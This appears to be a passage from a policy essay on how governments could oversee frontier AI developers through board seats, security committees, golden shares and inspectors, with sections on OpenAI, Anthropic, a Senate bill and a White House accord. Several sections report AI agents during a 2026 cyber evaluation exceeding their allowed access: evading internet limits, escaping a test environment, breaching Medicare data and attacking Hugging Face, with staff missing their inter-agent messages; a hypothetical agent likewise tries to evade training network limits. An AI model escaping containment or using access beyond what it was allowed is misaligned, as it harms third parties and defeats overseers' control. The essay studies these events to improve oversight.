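Neither attorney general obtained a seat or a say in who joins the safety committee. Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance. California's receives at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to study such a change at the nonprofit's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board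 committees must be available twice a year. The memorandum contains no express veto, but the notice period gives him time to go to court.

These terms would complicate any federal attempt to obtain a board seat by agreement. If the Department of Defense asked OpenAI for a share with the right to elect one director, the nonprofit would have to approve the new share. Because the share would end the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, the nonprofit would also have to notify California first. A state official could then go to court to challenge a seat that the federal government wanted for national security.

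### OpenAI's safety committee and the Hugging Face attack

Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company. This is better evidence than exists for most of the security directors at Sprint or the defence contractors, though it comes from the committee's own chair. Outsiders can't judge how much the delays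 achieved without knowing how long they lasted or what OpenAI changed.

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software. Not For Private Gain compiled a chronology from OpenAI's disclosures and other public accounts. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. OpenAI realised its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

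A power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing. The committee also oversees OpenAI's safety processes and can require other measures, so it could perhaps have stopped the evaluation. But someone would first have had to tell its members about the warnings, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone did.

The committee consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Unless the committee has help that OpenAI has not disclosed, its members depend heavily on what managers choose to report, like the inattentive directors whom GAO criticised at defence contractors in 1996.

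In September 2026 Kolter was still the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had about a month left to name another. If the nonprofit's board had replaced the company's directors, its members would therefore have been removing mostly themselves. The nonprofit also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, which gives it a financial reason to favour growth. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions is meant to counter this, but the same directors have to apply it.

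### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a private arrangement that no government required. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, with five trustees experienced in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic explained when announcing a later appointment that the existing trustees choose new ones after consulting the company.

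Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which carry no right to profits but allow it to elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the number of these directors was to increase gradually. By the time Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before a planned stock market flotation, the trust could elect and remove a majority of the board.

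NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic's trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Class T directors have enough votes to dismiss him, and the trustees could replace those directors if they refused. This process is slower than a direct veto, and it suits a disagreement about the company's general direction better than an urgent dispute over a model due for release the next day.

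Just before Anthropic's flotation, a company owned by its seven co-founders will receive a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Even a government that bought every ordinary voting share would have only 49.9 percent of those votes, so it could not gain a board seat by buying shares on the stock market.

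The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule Anthropic's trust if the employees support them. Employees will have their own class of shares, with votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a competent general governance body than one focused on AI safety.

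According to The Standard, the filing also provides that once most of the founders have gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. If one group comes up for election each year, someone who gained control of the votes would normally need two elections to replace a majority. Anthropic has long worried that authoritarians could gain control of AI, and this would slow down a hostile government as well as a hostile investor.

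The trustees could, however, choose to elect someone a government suggested, such as a retired intelligence chief, as a Class T director. This would not require a new law or a new class of shares. The government would then have a director it trusted but no right to keep them on the board, because the trustees could remove them.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), S. 4825, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. The bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in their own shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A federal fund would then own half of each company.

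The fund is mainly a way to share out money. It would distribute 5 percent of its average market value each year, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. That would be about $350 billion a year at the value given in the title of *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office. The press release also claims that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is only partly right, because although the government would have paid nothing for its shares, the fund and its payments to the public would still shrink.

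The bill would also give the government a say in how the companies are run. According to *An End to AI Competition*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, the President would appoint a commission of seven members, subject to Senate confirmation. The commission would vote the fund's shares and choose people to represent the fund on each company's board. At Comsat the President chose three directors himself, but under this bill the commission would make the choice. The commission would have to promote goals including worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability.

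The fund's power to block board decisions would depend on how many directors it had. Before Sanders released the bill's text, The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* reported that the government would have "equal board representation" and could block decisions that would harm the public. On a board of ten, five federal representatives voting together could defeat any proposal, but they would need a sixth vote to pass their own. If the other five directors also voted together, the company might be unable to approve a budget or hire a chief executive.

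A government's influence on a board depends more on its right to designate directors than on the size of its stake. Under Anthropic's planned share structure, a fund that held half of the ordinary voting shares would have about a quarter of the general votes and no vote on the Class T directors. At OpenAI, the nonprofit appoints the whole board. Unless the law overrode these arrangements, a federal fund could own half of either company and still be unable to elect a director.

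The bill would also require AI companies to operate separately from other businesses and not to share directors with them. This would make a federal director more useful at a company like Google, because the director would sit on a board that dealt only with AI instead of one that also deals with advertising and online video.

The same commission would be the largest shareholder in several competing developers. It would gain little when one of them took customers from another, so it might tolerate weaker competition and higher prices. But it would also have less reason to want any of them to win a race to release a dangerous model, and its directors could argue for the same safety precautions at every company. However, a government that relied on the fund to pay for health care or housing might be reluctant to approve a costly pause, a conflict that the U.S. government's golden share in U.S.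 Steel does not create.

Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, though the idea of sharing AI profits with the public has supporters within the industry. IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a Congressional Research Service report that warns of possible constitutional challenges. An obvious one is that the government would be taking private property without compensation. Calling the transfer a tax may help, but a court would probably consider what the measure does as well as what it is called.

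### OpenAI's reported offer

A few weeks after Sanders introduced the bill, Altman met Trump administration officials and proposed giving the government a stake in OpenAI, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026). The reported offer was 5 percent, without board seats. It would take a tenth as much from the other shareholders as the Sanders bill would, and the nonprofit would keep its power to choose directors.

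Wu's article in Lawfare distinguishes between mechanisms that redistribute the economic gains from AI and mechanisms that strengthen public oversight. A 5 percent stake without a board seat would redistribute a little of the gains and add almost no oversight, much like the government's larger holding in Intel. A golden share strengthens oversight but redistributes little, and the Sanders bill tries to achieve both goals.

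A passive stake could make oversight harder. If the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and an agency found a serious flaw in one of the company's models, publishing the finding would reduce the value of the government's own shares. The loss would be small for a national budget, but officials who had presented the stake as a good deal for taxpayers might find the announcement awkward.

Wu writes that Washington "has decided that it wants to own a piece" of AI. The bill and the offer are weak evidence for this, because the bill is a senator's proposal with little chance of passing and the offer came from a company.

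### The White House Accord

The federal government's main step in 2026 was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with four layers of protection: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

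The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment that each company will designate "an independent committee of the board of directors". The committee will receive reports from the safety teams and auditors and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

The design resembles the Government Security Committee at a foreign-owned defence contractor, except that the companies choose the committee members themselves and the four commitments do not include reporting to a federal agency.

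AI developers also choose their own auditors. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. At Global Crossing, government agencies had to approve the company's security auditor. An AI developer that can choose both its auditor and the tests has an incentive to choose lenient ones, though a serious auditor would want to protect its reputation.

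The board committee may change little at OpenAI and Anthropic, since both already had one that dealt with safety. It could matter more at a signatory whose directors had left safety to management.

Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the Accord. On 4 October he announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. This job does not include the power to inspect a company or halt a model. A presidential order in June had set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Officials could learn more about a model this way than through a board seat, but only if the developer took part.

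The companies were still setting up the controls two months after the signing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they met with officials on 3 December and agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance by then.

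These deadlines make the Accord easier to judge, because the public can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor. They carry no penalty, but a company that misses them risks embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law, since the Accord suggests that it may make sense to turn the commitments into legislation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposed another kind of outside scrutiny in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He promised that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, people from an independent organisation who work inside a developer and assess its models and safety measures. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will go ahead with the evaluators, but will slow its AI development only if the rest of the industry does too.

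An embedded evaluator could see much that a director would miss. Directors read reports and attend meetings, while an evaluator with enough access could test an unfinished model, examine records of its behaviour and talk to the engineers every day. An evaluator at OpenAI might have seen the agents' messages in May 2026, but might also have failed to understand them, as OpenAI's own staff did.

Evaluators also avoid the divided loyalties that are one of a nominee director's main difficulties. They do not owe a director's fiduciary duties, so a contract could let them report dangerous findings to the government. But neither pledge gives the government a right to choose the evaluators. A company that selects them and can end their contract may prefer people who cause little trouble.

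Unlike a director, an evaluator has no vote, and the pledges do not give evaluators the power to halt a model. If an evaluator at OpenAI thought a test was unsafe and the managers disagreed, the Safety and Security Committee would be the natural place to take the complaint. For this to work, the evaluator would need the right to contact the committee directly, and its part-time members would have to respond before the test ended.

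## Testing the designs on a frontier AI developer

Imagine an American company that trains frontier AI models. It has nine directors, no foreign owner and enough money to do without government contracts. When the whole board attends, five votes make a majority. The government could gain influence over the company in three ways:

- One appointed director: the government chooses one of the nine directors, who has an ordinary vote and may report security matters to a named agency.
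- A security committee: the company nominates three US citizens with security clearances, and an agency approves them. They are full directors, and their committee has the final word on security.
- A golden share: the government has nobody on the board, but the company needs its consent to move its best models' weights abroad, sell control, move its headquarters abroad or change these rules.

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

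In each case below, the government or its directors object and everyone else wants to go ahead.

| Decision | Time available | Information needed | One appointed director | Security committee | Golden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with dangerous cyber capability | Days or weeks | Test results and the strength of the safeguards | Loses 8–1 | Blocks it 3–0, if its authority covers releases | No veto |
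| Moving weights abroad | Months for a planned move | Who could reach the servers | Loses 8–1 | Blocks it 3–0 | Government can refuse |
| Selling control | Months | Who the buyer is and who finances it | Loses 8–1 | Loses 6–3 on the full board | Government can refuse |
| Continuing a risky training run | Hours | What the model did and whether it is contained | Probably no vote | Can order a pause, if it hears in time | No veto |

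### Releasing a model with dangerous cyber capability

The new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. The company has trained it to refuse such requests from the public. The chief executive wants to release it next week, before a rival's launch.

Managers normally decide on releases without the board, so the appointed director might learn of this one from the press. If the company's rules send the decision to the board, the director needs the votes of four other directors to stop the release. The best way to persuade them would be with evidence, such as a test in which outsiders got past the model's refusals in an afternoon.

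The committee can stop the release only if "security" includes what customers do with the model. At foreign-owned defence contractors, the equivalent committee protects classified and export-controlled information. A committee with the same job could guard the weights but have no say over a product's release, so the agreement would have to mention dangerous capabilities.

Adding model releases to the list of decisions the government can veto through its golden share would make it a licensing authority, and it would have to test each model before deciding. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the voluntary system that began in June 2026 gives the government 30 days' access to a model before its release. A veto that lapsed after 30 days would keep officials from delaying a release just by not replying.

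The government can also intervene without a board seat or a golden share. In 2026 it had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to a model called Fable 5, because the government believed it knew of a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review concludes that it remains unclear who has the authority to decide whether a frontier model is released. A written veto would at least settle who has that authority.

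### Moving the weights abroad

The company wants to run its best model in a foreign data centre, closer to its customers there, and the contract takes months to negotiate. The committee suits this decision well because it can set conditions, such as allowing only cleared American staff to administer the servers. The government could bargain for the same conditions in return for its consent under the golden share, but it would need engineers who knew what to ask for. The appointed director would be outvoted but could warn officials in time for them to use export controls, if those cover the model's weights.

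A veto is much weaker once the weights have been transferred. If they filled two terabytes, a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in under half an hour. U.S. Steel's charter voids acts taken without the required consent, but voiding a transfer does not delete a foreign copy. The rule should also cover remote access from abroad, since someone who can download the weights doesn't need the company to move them.

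### Selling control

Suppose another company offers to buy shares carrying most of the votes. The golden share works best here, because sales of control are rare and slow, and the government mainly needs to know who the buyer is. To block the sale in a board vote, the three committee members would need the support of two other directors, and the appointed director would need the support of four. The buyer might then remove them all, unless the charter protected their seats.

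CFIUS can already review foreign buyers, so the golden share adds most when the buyer is American. Its veto needs a definition of control that covers more than share sales. At Anthropic, for example, the trust can still appoint a majority of the directors after the November flotation (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), so someone who gained influence over the trustees could control the board without buying any shares.

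### Continuing a risky training run

On a Saturday night, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) tries to get around the limits on its internet access during training. The engineers on duty think the network has contained it. Pausing training would leave expensive computers idle.

This is the hardest case because the training run continues unless someone stops it. The golden share doesn't help, since it can only block new acts and the run has already started. The appointed director will hear of the problem at the next board meeting, if at all, and can call an earlier meeting only if the company's bylaws allow it. The state's director at ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary had the right to call meetings.

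The committee can act in time if, under its agreement, certain warning signs pause the run until a committee member approves continuing it. One member's approval should be enough, because three part-time directors may be hard to reach on a Saturday night. The warning signs also have to be fairly serious, because directors who receive ten calls a week will soon approve everything.

The government's nominee might want the run to continue anyway. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, arguing that the United States should not back away while other countries go ahead. A director who shared his view might vote with the managers.

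### What a director would have known in 2026

The events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 resembled the risky training run. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report, in which the company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The Medicare dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
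|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get around the limits on their internet access; around this time an internal team notices some of this |
| 18 June | An agent gets into non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on duty advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator-level control of an internal server, and takes it offline |
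| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI learns of the Medicare breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government |

Suppose a government-appointed director had sat on OpenAI's board, and the board had met on 30 June and 30 September. On 30 June the alert was three days old, and the staff on duty had already decided that the evaluation could continue. The board papers would probably have gone out before the alert. The September meeting would have come 71 days after OpenAI publicly admitted its role. A meeting on 15 July would hardly have been better, because the attack was over and OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

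More meetings would have helped only a little. The first internal sighting came 46 days before the attack, so a board that met every 91 days had about an even chance of meeting in between. But someone would still have had to put the sighting on the agenda. OpenAI writes that even in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another. A director therefore could not have learned it from them.

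A duty to report would have mattered most in the two weeks before the attack. Suppose OpenAI had been required to tell a security committee within 24 hours if an agent showed any sign of trying to escape its test environment, and to get the committee's consent before restarting tests after a break-in. The committee would have learned of the first alert by 28 June and of the compromised server by 6 July. It would then have had to decide whether the evaluations could resume on 7 July.

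It might have said yes. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, and the agents found another. But a committee with its own technical adviser might have asked what the agents had been writing to each other.

OpenAI has since said it will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can pause a run. Its description of the new protocol includes no deadline for telling the board or a government. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson said in July that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident, but this oversight came after the attack.

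The Medicare breach exposed a different failure. OpenAI knew about the breach but was slow to tell the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company had logged the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Australia 29 days later, in an email to a publicly listed address, and the news took nine more days to reach the Prime Minister's office. If OpenAI had been obliged to tell victims within 72 hours of discovering a breach, Australia would have known by 15 August.

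An American government director might not have helped, since that person would have reported to Washington. The developer therefore needs a duty to notify the victim as well as its own government. It also needs a duty to search old records, because OpenAI did not find the June breach until August.

California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, but it defines these mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in at a health agency that exposed no personal records may not count. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

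### A legal basis for US-owned developers

The FOCI and CFIUS rules apply when a foreign interest is involved. A foreign minority investor might bring an American developer partly under them, but the remedies would address that investor's influence, not the dangers of the company's models. To address those dangers, the government would need another legal basis. The main options are a statute, a contract condition and a voluntary sale of shares.

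Congress could create board seats by statute, as it did at Comsat. A statute could cover every developer above a certain size, protect the directors from dismissal and allow them to report to an agency. It would be hard to pass, but a president who acted alone would have weaker legal authority. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman after he seized the country's steel mills without their owners' consent.

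The government could also use its power as a customer. The Department of Defense might require a security committee at any developer that handles classified work, whoever owns it. This would be quicker than passing a statute, but a developer could avoid the committee by giving up the contracts. The Lawfare article predicts that somebody would eventually sue if the government regularly demanded shares in return for contracts or licences. Requiring a committee to protect the contract's own secrets would be easier to defend in court.

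The third method is voluntary. The developer creates a class of preferred shares, which usually have priority over ordinary shares for dividends, and gives that class the right to elect one director. The government buys the whole class.

The government can offer a company benefits in return, as it did with the mining company MP Materials. According to Universal Asset Owners' *When the State Joins the Cap Table*, the Pentagon combined $400 million of preferred shares and a warrant (a right to buy more shares) with a $150 million loan and a guaranteed minimum price for ten years. An AI developer might care more about electricity, computer chips and building permits.

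Investing in a company does not by itself give a government influence over it. At Intel, the US government has no board seat or special rights to information, and it agreed to vote with the board, according to Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps* (2026).

The legal authority for such purchases is broad but untested. The Lawfare article finds that the laws behind the recent deals mostly neither authorise nor forbid the government to take shares. The government needs money appropriated by Congress to buy them, and a 1945 law may restrict it from acquiring control of a company. A developer that agreed to the sale would be unlikely to sue.

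The government could probably start with a contract condition, because that requires neither a new law nor a willing seller. Only a statute would bind a developer that refused both the contract and the money, and such a developer might be the one the government most wanted to watch.

### Google DeepMind and other parts of larger groups

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so a government director on Alphabet's board would spend much of the time on business other than AI. A golden share in Alphabet would have a similar problem unless its vetoes covered only the AI business.

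The alternative is to put the directors on the board of a subsidiary that holds the weights and runs the dangerous tests. ByteDance's state director sat on a subsidiary's board, and the outside directors at foreign-owned defence contractors also sit on subsidiary boards. But if Alphabet's engineers administered the subsidiary's servers, they could copy a model without asking the subsidiary's committee. The agreement would have to bind Alphabet too and give the subsidiary real control over access.

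Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a ban on moving model weights out of the United States would need an exception for its researchers in Britain, or it would stop them from doing much of their work.

### One official on rival boards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 American antitrust law, would generally prevent the government from appointing the same expert to the boards of several developers, even though that would be convenient. It bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a modest size. The law makes exceptions when the competing sales are small, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete in their main business.

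The government could appoint a different person to each board, but antitrust agencies have argued that a firm can also break the rule by placing different representatives on the boards of rival companies. That argument may not apply to the government, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, was not subject to antitrust liability.

The practical danger remains, because two officials who share an office could pass launch dates and prices between developers. They could also warn every developer about the same flaw, which would be one of the main benefits of appointing them. The appointing agency could let them share security findings but forbid them to discuss commercial plans. Golden shares avoid the problem, since the rule applies to directors and officers.

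### A government with several roles

The government buys AI models, regulates the companies that make them and might also appoint directors to their boards. The Cairo Review describes a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which wanted to rule out the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon had appointed a director to Anthropic's board, that director would have been present when the board discussed how to respond.

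The government may also want a dangerous capability for itself. Press reports in June suggested that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that relies on such a model has a reason to keep it powerful and to say little about its flaws.

*OpenAI新任董事会高官* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, claims that the head of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit while keeping his government job. The claim is unconfirmed. The arrangement would make him responsible both for testing OpenAI's models independently and for the success of the nonprofit that controls the company.

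The usual answer is to separate the government's roles as customer, regulator and appointer of directors. A body that neither buys AI nor enforces rules against developers could appoint the directors, who would leave the room when the board discussed government contracts. This would work for a sales negotiation, but it is harder when the question is whether a model is too dangerous to release, because the same facts matter to the customer, the regulator and the director.

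### Who could do the job

Observer reports that since January 2025 federal agencies have committed $30.8 billion to 49 equity and similar deals, while the government is still building the expertise to oversee them. It also warns that some of the experts are only moonlighting in government and will leave.

Security committees at five developers would need only 15 people in total, and DCSA already vets many more candidates than that every year for defence contractors. Finding people who are both skilled and independent would be harder. Most people who understand how to train a frontier model have worked for a developer, and many own shares in one. DCSA's rule against any earlier involvement with the company would exclude some of the best candidates.

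A committee could instead include one technical member who had left the industry and sold any shares, alongside two people experienced in security or business. It would also need permanent staff. TikTok's proposed agreement relied on Oracle's engineers because no director could have checked the code alone. In 2018 the Defense Security Service called attending quarterly meetings a minimum for outside directors, and at a frontier developer the work might be close to full-time.

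### R Street's case against state holdings

R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that government ownership of technology companies reliably leads to stagnation, cronyism and decline. It offers three European cases:

- Deutsche Telekom: Germany kept a large stake after privatising the company in 1996. The company protected its old copper network, and Germany fell behind in broadband.
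- Airbus: the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule, at an initial cost of $7 billion to the parent company. The French president and the German chancellor then bargained over which country would lose jobs.
- Renault: in 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake from 15 to almost 20 percent. It used the votes to defeat a proposal that would have kept one vote for each share.

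The cases do not support such a broad conclusion. Any former monopoly has a reason to protect its old network, and R Street does not compare Deutsche Telekom with a similar company in fully private hands. It concedes that Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing. Renault is its clearest example of political interference, but France prevailed there through ordinary shares and the extra votes given to long-term shareholders.

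None of these holdings was a golden share, although R Street uses the term for partial stakes in general. Its evidence therefore counts more against a large stake, such as the one in the Sanders bill, than against a veto over moving model weights abroad. Its only example of a real golden share is the one at U.S. Steel, where the government threatened a veto to keep a plant open. That example does support R Street's fear that politicians will use such powers to protect jobs.

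R Street also argues that AI developers need to move quickly and take risks. A veto over releases would hold them back, especially if foreign rivals did not face one. A veto over the sale of control would hardly affect the engineers' daily work.

Its best argument concerns speech. People use AI models to form beliefs, and a government with influence over a developer could press the developer to change what its models say about politics. A slight change across millions of answers would be harder to notice than a closed factory. Officials who forced such a change could face a constitutional claim even if the government lacked a majority on the board, but someone would first have to discover the change.

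A narrow mandate would reduce this risk. The agreement could limit the government to named security matters, bar it from decisions about what models say, and require written reasons that a court could review. The European court approved similar limits in the Belgian gas case. A government can also pressure a company through contracts and permits, so refusing it a board seat would not remove the risk.

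### Directors or inspectors

An inspector could do much of this work without joining the board. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an evaluator, who can look and warn, from a supervisor, who can also stop something. It proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that no company pays its own supervisors directly. The supervisors could stop a developer from starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model or letting agents work outside a closed test environment.

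Inspectors share the advantages of embedded evaluators, and they can also visit competing developers without breaking section 8. But they may see only the technical work, while a director can vote on a merger or on whether to keep the chief executive.

Inspectors invited by a company have less power than those with a legal right to enter. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report describes how the agents worked together. The period they examined began on 7 July, when the evaluations resumed, so it left out the 27 June decision to let an evaluation continue.

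Legal powers do not guarantee action either. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Swiss bank supervisor FINMA, which had been concerned about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would keep officials further from the developer. The government would license private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. This protection gives companies a reason to join, and the private bodies might attract better-paid experts than a government agency could. However, developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but their success would depend largely on whether the government was willing to withdraw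 a certifier's licence.

Observer recommends another option, a senior employee responsible for national security. Its own example shows the weakness of this idea. Nvidia said its new compliance chief would answer to the board, but within a week it placed the post under the chief executive.

Anyone who stops profitable work needs support from outside the company. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Three government-approved directors could face a similar revolt if they halted a major release. They would be in a stronger position if a statute required the halt, because the company could not end the halt by replacing them.
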